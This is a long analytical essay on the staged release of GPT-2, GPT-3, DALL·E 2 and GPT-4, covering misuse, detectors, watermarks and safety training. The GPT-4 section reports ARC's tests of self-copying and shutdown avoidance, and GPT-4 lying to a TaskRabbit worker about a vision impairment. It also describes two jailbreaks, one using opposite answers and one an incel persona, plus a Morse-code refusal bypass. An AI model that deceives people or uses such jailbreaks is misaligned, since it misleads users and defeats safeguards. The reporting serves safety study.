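OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released the full model on 5 November, 264 days later. Anyone could download a near equal from 22 August, 189 days after the announcement, but OpenAI kept restricting the full model for another 75 days.

Shevlane's estimate is less precise, at about four to seven months. The upper figure runs to the release of CTRL. The lower one probably allows for the chance that an impostor with a plausible name could have got the largest Grover model by email. The delay held back an organisation with engineers and $50,000 only for as long as it took to train a copy. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, makes the same point about the Brown copy.

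OpenAI's partners ran their better survey of readers in October, and OpenAI released its RoBERTa detector in November. Both came after the effective delay had ended, so they count for less as results of it. The defensive work finished in time was mainly GLTR, Grover, the text samples and OpenAI's weak first classifier. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2, alongside the small gain in the credibility of its text, which the company emphasised in public.

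### Was the danger overstated?

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should therefore stop having babies. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* collected this and other reactions. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued at length for releasing the model in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He pointed out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase sample have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second, and he thought that none of the samples were good enough for direct misuse.

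The evidence on GPT-2 itself favoured the critics of the delay. In November, when the Brown copy had been public for more than ten weeks, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. The company's monitoring was limited, but large amounts of synthetic propaganda would have been hard to miss.

Zhang's remedy has less support. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power when everybody knows about them. He argued that Photoshop did not ruin society because people learned to distrust photographs. But the GLTR students knew they were looking for fakes, and without the tool they still did worse than someone who distrusted every text would have. Readers can know that fakes exist without being able to identify them. Zhang could fairly reply that general suspicion is enough if it makes people check where a text came from.

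### Was it publicity?

Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that OpenAI had shown the large model to journalists under embargo but, as far as he knew, not to any outside researchers. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor, mocked the "puffy press release" in a post that Zeus News reproduces. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the "too dangerous to release" headline was overwrought but found GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike.

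Shevlane's interviews are the best evidence of OpenAI's motives, though they give the company's own account after the fact. The senior member said that colleagues had worried about releasing the model before the American elections of November 2018, so the concern predated the press campaign. He also said the company wanted to make a symbolic break with normal publishing and to frame the debate before Google announced something similar. OpenAI sought attention, but apparently at least as much for its release policy as for the model. The embargoed briefings were still a poor way to win over researchers, whose cooperation the policy depended on.

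### Did the delay hurt research?

Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. GLTR is a counterexample, since it needed only public material. Zellers's team also lost little time, starting Grover in April and finishing in late May. But both Grover and the Brown copy relied on computing power from Google, and groups without such help had to wait. The restriction also made people repeat work that OpenAI had already done.

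Zhang's larger fear was that other laboratories would imitate OpenAI and end the field's habit of sharing. He was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date, which it never did.

### Breathing room and precedent

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, gave an early assessment in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He compared a sudden release to publishing a software flaw before anyone can repair it. He expected that copying the model would take at least a couple of months and cost up to about $100,000, which would give people some time to prepare. But he worried that a foreign government could easily pay that sum, while the people who needed defences could not. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

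His cost estimate was about right for one careful attempt, and the breathing room lasted roughly three times his minimum. Researchers used that time, but it is less clear whether anyone who runs a social network or an election did. Zellers and colleagues urged platforms to scan news articles on upload, much as YouTube scans videos, and to have people check the results. Gehrmann and colleagues reported 30,000 page views in GLTR's first month and enquiries from news sites and policy researchers. Neither team named a platform or election authority that had used its detector.

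Supporters of the delay mostly valued it as practice. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called it a useful experiment that had revealed subtle problems in deciding when to publish. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare around it.

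Several companies followed OpenAI's precedent. Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21 waited for OpenAI before releasing their larger models, and in early 2020 Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model. Few of these companies seem to have been persuaded of the danger. AI21 said that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, and Shevlane's source at OpenAI attributed NVIDIA's caution to fear of bad press. Companies can also order their staff not to publish, which universities generally can't. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI but still released CTRL. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, which seems fair because the norm held for half a year among people who had no obligation to follow it.

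Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes him as saying that forecasts are hard to time even when their general direction is right. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

### What became of text detection

Researchers kept building on the 2019 tools. Two of them fed GLTR's output into a neural network to detect machine-written reviews. But language models improved and multiplied, and detectors now had to recognise text from many of them. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (January 2023) announced such a detector two months after ChatGPT appeared. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26 per cent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it on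 20 July because of its low accuracy.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, at those rates the classifier flags 26 of them and 81 of the 900 human essays, so about three in four flags are false. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if machines wrote more than about 26 per cent of the essays. The 95 per cent figure from 2019 is not directly comparable, because that detector only had to recognise one known model.

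Universities still adopted detectors widely. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software, had checked 65 million essays with its own detector in three months. At that volume, even one false alarm per hundred human essays would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongly suspected students. These detectors were new products for the ChatGPT era. The work of 2019 had supplied methods and warnings, but no detector that schools could rely on in 2023.

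When it withdrew the classifier, OpenAI said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from. In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on the classifier, called making AI output detectable one of the most immediate technical questions. One approach is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the developer adds as the model writes. In a simple version, a secret key marks half of all possible words as favoured at each step, and the model chooses those words slightly more often. A 200-word human text will contain about 100 favoured words by chance, and the probability that it contains 130 or more is below 1 in 50,000. Someone checking for the watermark can therefore keep false alarms rare, which is difficult with ordinary detectors.

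Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, and the European Union's AI Act, passed the same year, requires developers to mark synthetic text in a form that software can read. But rewording a text weakens the watermark, and anyone who runs a model from its published weights can leave it out. A watermark would have done little to help identify text from GPT-2, because people could download the model or train it themselves. By May 2024, as Willison noted, training the smallest version from scratch took 90 minutes and cost $20.

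## GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, 2020–2022: waiting lists and monitored access

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it began giving approved customers access to the model through an API (application programming interface). Customers could build products that sent text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers and got text back.

Structured access of this kind lets a developer record and block requests, limit how much each customer generates, and close accounts, because every request passes through its own computers. In the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI could not withdraw a model size once it had released it, but with GPT-3 it could admit customers and later revoke their access.

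When it launched the service, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing GPT-3's weights: safety, its need for revenue, and the expense of running the model, which meant that few organisations other than large companies could have used the weights anyway. Because all three reasons supported the same decision, the decision is weak evidence of how much safety mattered.

Developers had to wait on a list before they could experiment with GPT-3, and they needed OpenAI's approval for each application before the public could use it. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how its maker would deal with misuse. OpenAI considered an application especially risky if it let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject. The company said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, fake grassroots campaigns or similar purposes.

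OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, 525 days (about 17 months) after the launch. The list probably delayed public access to a model of that size by closer to 14 months, because the Israeli firm AI21 opened a model of about the same size to anyone who signed up in August 2021.

### The misuse OpenAI saw

OpenAI had expected people to use GPT-3 for influence operations, in which a government or political group covertly tries to sway opinion, and it designed its rules and detection systems largely around that risk. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that after almost two years of service, the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some kinds of misuse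 and had underestimated how common others would be.

This is better evidence of misuse than anything from 2019, when OpenAI could only search public forums for discussion of GPT-2. But the company published no breakdown by type and no estimate of how much misuse it had missed. Tens of thousands of developers were using its models by late 2021, so "hundreds" might mean about one in a hundred. Some of those hundreds, though, may have been users of a developer's product rather than developers.

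The restriction also skews the evidence about influence operations. State propagandists had good reason to avoid a service that vetted its customers and monitored what they wrote, so the relative shortage of such campaigns on GPT-3 doesn't show that propagandists had no use for a language model. The spam cases are more informative because spammers used the service despite the vetting.

Monitoring also showed that capping the length of GPT-3's output had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI had set the caps because earlier influence operations involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. After a pilot with longer text showed how little the caps did, it came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger.

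OpenAI admitted that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic material out of the training text as aggressively as it might have. It also admitted that it was slow to act on misuse that its policies did not cover. It found that academic tests for bias and toxicity often missed the problems it met in practice. It built its own tests and classifiers and used them to clean the training data of later models.

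OpenAI learned this more because it controlled the service than because it had a waiting list. It would have learned almost none of it if it had released the weights. If it had opened the API to everyone with the same monitoring, it would probably have learned the same things faster, but more people would have misused the model in the meantime. OpenAI kept monitoring use after the waiting list ended.

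### GPT-3 as a propaganda writer

One study from this period did need special access. OpenAI gave free use of GPT-3 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, while the public was still waiting for access. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, usually with a person writing the prompts and choosing among the results.

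| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline, in a given worldview | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new point of view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory | Easily matched the style; effect on believers unknown |
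| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a race, religion or other group | Credible within minutes with a human editor; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change people's minds on foreign policy | Shifted survey answers |

For the persuasion task, the researchers surveyed people about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China. Respondents read short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. Some changed their position on each issue, and the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled after five messages.

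That is a large effect for so little reading, but the survey recorded what people said just after reading one side of the case. Many respondents probably had no firm view on sanctions on China already. In a real campaign, they would also see opposing messages, and most of them would scroll past the campaign's messages. CSET, however, called its findings a low-end estimate, because a government with more money and fewer scruples could get more out of the model.

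The survey could not establish whether GPT-3 was any better than the propagandists already at work. A later experiment, described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), compared how persuasive American respondents found six real propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns and GPT-3's articles on the same topics. GPT-3's were nearly as persuasive. If a machine can nearly match human propagandists, its main advantage is producing more text at lower cost, which is what OpenAI had worried about with GPT-2.

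CSET's results agree with what OpenAI learned from its customers. GPT-3 needed the least help with short, repetitive messages, the form that OpenAI came to fear after its length caps failed. CSET concluded that detecting machine-written text was a poor defence and recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread it. Social networks were already removing fake accounts, so the study mainly gave them a reason to continue.

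The Georgetown researchers could have done the same work with published weights, given enough computing power. The restriction mattered because their findings came out six months before OpenAI opened the service, when the company could still change the rules. OpenAI's November 2021 content rules banned material for political campaigning, but its announcement did not credit the study.

### Safeguards before the waiting list ended

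OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards had made it possible to open GPT-3 to everyone in supported countries. It cited as examples the Instruct models (versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow a user's intentions), a more truthful way of answering questions, and a free filter that developers could run on the model's output. It said it would keep reviewing applications and monitoring for misuse. It banned all adult content because its systems could not reliably tell which material was harmful.

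These were real model safeguards, and the full GPT-2 had none when OpenAI published it. It is doubtful that they needed 17 months of restricted access. OpenAI said developers overwhelmingly preferred the Instruct models to the original GPT-3, so the company had a commercial reason to build them anyway. The announcement included no figures, such as how much harmful text the filter caught, and no standard the safeguards had to meet. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI opened the service because it had become safe enough or because the business was ready to grow.

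### DALL·E 2 and its first users

DALL·E 2 makes images from a written description. OpenAI released it more cautiously than GPT-3, which paying developers had used while scholars were still examining its tendency to associate Muslims with violence. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the new model in February 2022. One of their main recommendations was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI did so. When the preview began on 6 April, about 400 people had access, including staff, board members, and academics and artists chosen by OpenAI. No one was allowed to use the images commercially.

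From 18 May 2022, OpenAI admitted up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2 from a waiting list. In July it began a paid beta, which brought in more than a million users, and on 28 September it removed the list. The slow start was due to server capacity as well as safety. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2022), OpenAI set a limit of 50 images a day in the research phase to reduce the strain on its servers.

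Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues were keen to release the model because others were catching up. OpenAI conceded in its own risk document that even a harmless preview might prompt others to invest more in the technology. If so, previewing a model can shorten the time the preview is meant to provide.

### Filtering the training images

OpenAI built several of DALL·E 2's protections into the training data before the preview. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which OpenAI published while access was still limited, explains how they worked.

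OpenAI wanted to train DALL·E 2 on as little graphic violence and sexual content as possible. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each category, improved them by having people label the images the classifiers were most likely to get wrong, and then used them to filter hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the threshold to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if that meant losing many acceptable images. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later but can hardly remove what the model has already learned. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the images, and most of those removed broke no rule.

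To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the filtered images and the other on the full set. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when prompted for it, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, while the filtered copy drew almost only men.

OpenAI checked the captions to find out why. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

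Its remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Dogs are now a third of what remains, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, using equal samples of both. If the classifier gives a probability p that an image is from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is

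p / (1 − p).

An image with p = 0.8 belongs to a type that is four times as common in the unfiltered set as in the filtered set, so it gets a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude. A very accurate classifier would learn to recognise the images that the filters had removed and treat all the remaining ones alike, so the weights would correct nothing.

With the weights applied, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1 per cent either way. The weights corrected only the bias that filtering had added, so men still dominated the pictures of chief executives, as they had originally. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters less selective for the next model, which added training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

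OpenAI also tried to stop the model from copying its training images. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 captions from the training set and found a few hundred near copies, mostly simple graphics that appeared many times in the data with small variations. It then removed the near duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the training set. A model trained on the remaining images produced no copies in the same test, and human judges slightly preferred its images.

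The report on how OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data is unusually detailed, and other developers could reuse the methods. But OpenAI did the filtering before it trained the model, so the work was part of development, and the months of limited access contributed nothing to it.

### Faces, prompts and violations

The preview did contribute to the rules on faces. OpenAI at first asked users not to share realistic images that included a face. On 21 June it lifted the restriction, saying that the system would now reject uploaded photographs with realistic faces and block attempts to depict public figures. OpenAI reported no success rate for either protection. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) attributed both to OpenAI's fear of fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. It also pointed out that a realistic picture of invented children in a war zone deceives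 people without showing anyone famous, and that OpenAI had only a written rule against such images.

In July OpenAI tried to make the people in DALL·E 2's images more varied. The change applied when a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI had designed and evaluated it partly using biased images that preview users had flagged.

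The twelvefold figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96. The technique also seems to have left the model itself unchanged. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, describes researchers who noticed that DALL·E 2 appeared to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to their prompts. Extra words can change who appears in a picture of a firefighter, but they do little about stereotypes in the rest of the scene. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) argues more broadly that social groups overlap in too many ways for developers to correct each bias separately.

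OpenAI's only published figures on violations come from the first six weeks of the DALL·E 2 research preview. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05 per cent were flagged as possible violations of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those flags. That comes to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

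The Decoder applied the rate to all 3 million images and estimated about 450 violations. That is an overestimate, because users did not download or share everything they made. If they downloaded or shared one image in ten, the number would be at most 45. The rate was low, but it covers a few thousand people at most, many chosen by OpenAI and all at risk of losing a coveted account. It also leaves out violations that nobody flagged. By September, 1.5 million people were making 2 million images a day, and OpenAI's announcement that month gave no new rate.

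### Stable Diffusion ends the wait

During the preview, the public could already use weaker image generators such as DALL-E Mini, a volunteer project. Midjourney, a commercial service, opened to everyone in July, but it ran its model on its own servers and could refuse requests. In August, Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion, which people could run on their own computers without the company being able to refuse requests.

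According to the French news site ActuIA, Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022. The model leaked before its public release, and users of the forum 4chan began making nude images with it. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfaked celebrities* page dates the resulting fake pornography of celebrities to 17 August. Stability AI released the weights publicly on 22 August.

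Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections. A licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a safety classifier removed unwanted images by default, though users could adjust it or switch it off. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a gaming computer could supply. Stability AI (2023) later told the US Congress that it published its models to promote access for all and to let developers freely adapt them.

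DALL·E 2's effective delay therefore lasted 138 days, from 6 April to 22 August, or a few days less if the leak is taken as the end. Although Stable Diffusion did not match DALL·E 2 in every respect, it was the better tool for the misuse OpenAI feared most, because it would depict real people and nobody could close the user's account.

OpenAI ended its waiting list 37 days later. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributed the change to stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and did not mention competitors. The filters probably had improved, but by then keeping people out of DALL·E 2 prevented much less harm than it once had, and OpenAI was losing customers to competitors each week it kept the list.

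### What Google's withholding of Imagen produced

Google described its image generator, Imagen, in May 2022 but did not release the code or a public demo. Human raters preferred Imagen's images to DALL·E 2's. The Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), cites the risk of harassment and misinformation and the contents of the training data as reasons for withholding them. Part of that data came from LAION-400M, a public dataset in which outside auditors had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

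Google's small internal checks suggested that Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin tones and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The Imagen paper measures neither tendency, and leaves a full study and a framework for letting outsiders examine the model to future work. The best-measured weakness it reports is in image quality. Raters shown a real photograph and an Imagen picture chose Imagen's as the more realistic 39.5 per cent of the time, and 43.9 per cent when images of people were excluded.

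Google carefully explained why it withheld Imagen but produced few findings that others could use. The LAION audit was more useful, and the auditors did not need Imagen for it because the dataset was public. The public still got a similar tool three months after the Imagen paper, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on images from LAION's larger successor dataset.

### Defences outside the companies

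No outside defence against synthetic images seems to have been in wide use by August 2022. An industry group that included Adobe and Microsoft had published a standard for recording an image's origin that January, but such a record helps only if the software that makes the image attaches it and later users leave it in place. OpenAI's defences mostly covered only its own service. *New and improved content moderation tooling*, which OpenAI published in August, offered developers a free classifier for harmful text, but only for text from OpenAI's API. Outsiders could use the test data released with it. Reddit closed several forums for AI-generated pornography under its rule against intimate images shared without consent, which did not result from DALL·E 2's preview.

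The most serious misuse of open image generators has been making sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images on a single dark-web forum and warned that offenders could download all the software they needed and work offline. Deceptive synthetic media remain common in 2026, but newer cases are harder to tie to open image models. For example, the AI Incident Database records a September 2026 campaign against Democratic candidates for the US Senate that used cloned celebrity voices and fake news videos, but it does not identify the software used.

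## GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023: the months of testing before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much more capable language model than GPT-3, in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It kept the model secret for most of that time, whereas it had told the public about GPT-2 and DALL·E 2 while still restricting access to them.

The main record of this interval is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks released alongside it. The card reports six months of safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model. The full interval was slightly longer, 195 to 225 days, depending on when in August training ended. OpenAI had begun some safety testing before then, on saved copies of the unfinished model.

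The system card describes two versions of the model: GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had few safeguards, and GPT-4-launch, which was released to the public. OpenAI's staff red-teamed GPT-4-launch on 10 March, four days before the release. They had already tested similar versions, so their earlier findings probably still applied. The outside experts had worked only with early versions and predecessors of GPT-4-launch.

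### What the outside experts found

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4, and eventually engaged more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, AI alignment, law, education, economics and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledges that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection process favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

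| Area | What the testers got from GPT-4 | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Public but hard-to-find information, in a form a non-expert could follow | Vague or wrong on multi-step instructions; no new biochemical substances |
| Hacking | Explanations of some flaws in short programs | Poor at writing code to exploit them |
| Phishing | Realistic emails, given background on the target | Poor at listing targets or using recent news |
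| Propaganda | Text to rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor | Factual errors where reliability mattered |

The testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought this would most help people without scientific training. The comparison is useful because it measures what the model adds to tools everyone already has, but OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or testers. Someone who finishes the research faster also still needs materials and a laboratory.

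One tester connected GPT-4 to programs that could search the chemical literature, suggest changes to a molecule and check whether a supplier sold the result. The system found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and the same method could find substitutes for a dangerous chemical. The tester then ordered one of the compounds. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew that the buyer was a university researcher or had made a mistake.

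Even if GPT-4 refused to help, a buyer could find the compound in other ways and order it from a supplier with weak checks. The experiment found a possible gap in these checks, a defence outside the model, at most seven months before GPT-4's public release. OpenAI called for further investigation across suppliers and countries but did not report that any supplier had changed its procedures.

### The trial of autonomous abilities

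The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. Beth Barnes, who led this work, wrote that ARC did not think the systems of the time were capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then examined whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money and set up more copies of itself. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

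In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked if GPT-4 was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

This shows that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie when a task called for one. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could survive on its own, which requires many steps in a row to go right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete a 20-step plan about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the full task, and OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable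 of it.

The limits of the trial matter because, by the same arithmetic, a modest improvement in each step can make a large difference to the whole task. ARC never had the final model, which was better at solving some problems and could take in more text at once, and it could not fine-tune GPT-4 for the tasks. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, with ARC's own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge these abilities reliably, and it released the model before ARC had run those experiments.

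ARC's account of the trial is dated 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release. It is on the website of METR, which grew out of ARC's testing team, and also covers tests of Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The trial's most lasting result was probably the practice of having an outside group test a model for a specific dangerous ability before release.

### From findings to safeguards

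OpenAI filtered some erotic text out of the training data before it trained GPT-4, so the delay did not produce that safeguard. Most of the other safeguards came from training done after August 2022.

OpenAI first collected examples of good answers, including refusals, and fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate them. Human raters then ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much a typical rater would like an answer. Finally, GPT-4 generated answers, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-4 to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

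The method left gaps where OpenAI had not given the raters clear enough instructions. GPT-4 still answered some requests it should have refused, and it also refused harmless ones or hedged too much. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models, in which a second copy of GPT-4 grades each answer against a rubric written by people. A simple rubric has four options:

- a refusal in the style OpenAI wants
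- a refusal in the wrong style, such as an evasive one
- an answer containing forbidden material
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The first option earns a reward when the prompt asks for help with a crime. When OpenAI knows the prompt is harmless, answering earns a reward and refusing does not. One of the actual rubrics has 18 options, which cover, among other things, whether a refusal gives reasons.

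The rule-based score is added to the one from the ordinary reward model. In simplified form, with a weight w,

total reward = preference score + w × rule score.

Suppose the preference score is 0.8 for a fluent answer explaining how to launder money and 0.5 for a plain refusal. Without the rules, training would favour the answer. If the rule score is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the answer, the refusal gets the higher total score when the rule score's weight, w, is more than 0.3. OpenAI chose its weights to overcome such unwanted preferences, and also rewrote some of the conflicting rankings.

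OpenAI used the outside testers' prompts in training, along with prompts from consenting customers, public datasets and language models. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, then used the rubrics to check that GPT-4 answered them. Without such examples, a model might learn to refuse every question containing the word "poison", including one from a worried parent. Raters also tried to trick the model into breaking its rules, and OpenAI trained it on the results.

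To reduce invented facts, OpenAI prompted GPT-4 to list the false claims in one of its own answers, rewrite the answer without them and check it again, up to five times. If the final check found no false claims, OpenAI used the old and new answers as a pair to train the reward model. This method depends on GPT-4 detecting its own errors. OpenAI also used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, which it could collect only because it had released ChatGPT, with a weaker model, before GPT-4.

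### What the safety work changed

On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content. It followed OpenAI's policies 29 per cent more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm. Both are relative changes, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered about 7.

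In another test, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time when continuing snippets from the web, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. Raters who did not know which model wrote each answer preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 per cent of about 5,200 prompts. As with GPT-3's Instruct models, OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to do much of this work anyway.

These figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, so they don't measure what the delay achieved. Part of the improvement may come from GPT-4 being better at following instructions in general. Measuring the effect of the delay would require comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch, but for harmful requests OpenAI gives only examples, which it says it picked by hand. In one, the early version explains how to make a dangerous chemical in a kitchen and the launch version refuses. The closest thing to a before-and-after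 figure comes from a test of truthfulness built around popular misconceptions, where accuracy rose from about 30 per cent for an earlier version to about 60 per cent.

An average over many prompts is also a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined user, who needs only one trick that works and can share it. OpenAI published two such "jailbreaks" against the launch version. One asked the model to answer every question twice, with the second answer being the opposite of what it would normally write. The other used the system message, where developers put standing instructions, to tell the model that, for academic purposes, it held the views of an incel (a member of a misogynist online subculture). OpenAI called this one of the most effective methods at the time.

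GPT-4-launch sometimes produced harmful content in response to direct requests, without any trick in the prompt. When asked to reword an antisemitic statement so that Twitter would not remove it, the model politely expressed "strong disagreement and dislike" towards followers of Judaism. OpenAI had designed and tested most of its safeguards in English. After it connected GPT-4 to the image generator DALL·E 3, an engineer named Shane Jones found that GPT-4 accepted some image requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

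OpenAI warned that fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour and that the model was still capable of what it refused to do. As with GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private, so it could keep improving the safeguards after release. This weakens the case that it had to finish them first. Without the delay, the public would have had GPT-4-early, which would have answered many more dangerous questions while OpenAI worked on the fixes.

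### The forecasts about a longer wait

OpenAI also waited because it feared that releasing GPT-4 would speed up competition between AI developers and lead them to cut corners on safety. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect signs of such competition.

The forecasters predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months and does not explain why. It also does not give the size of the predicted effect, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning was. OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental.

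Nobody can test the forecast, because the longer delay never happened. There are reasons to doubt it would have done much by March 2023, when ChatGPT had already set off the rush of investment. OpenAI noted that recent releases had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect when a product offers the public something new and easy to use. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by increasing other countries' demand for competing products, which a delay would only postpone.

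### Bing and the test in India

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, though Microsoft did not confirm this until OpenAI released the model five weeks later. According to a Business Today (2023) summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing because it might give inaccurate and strange answers.

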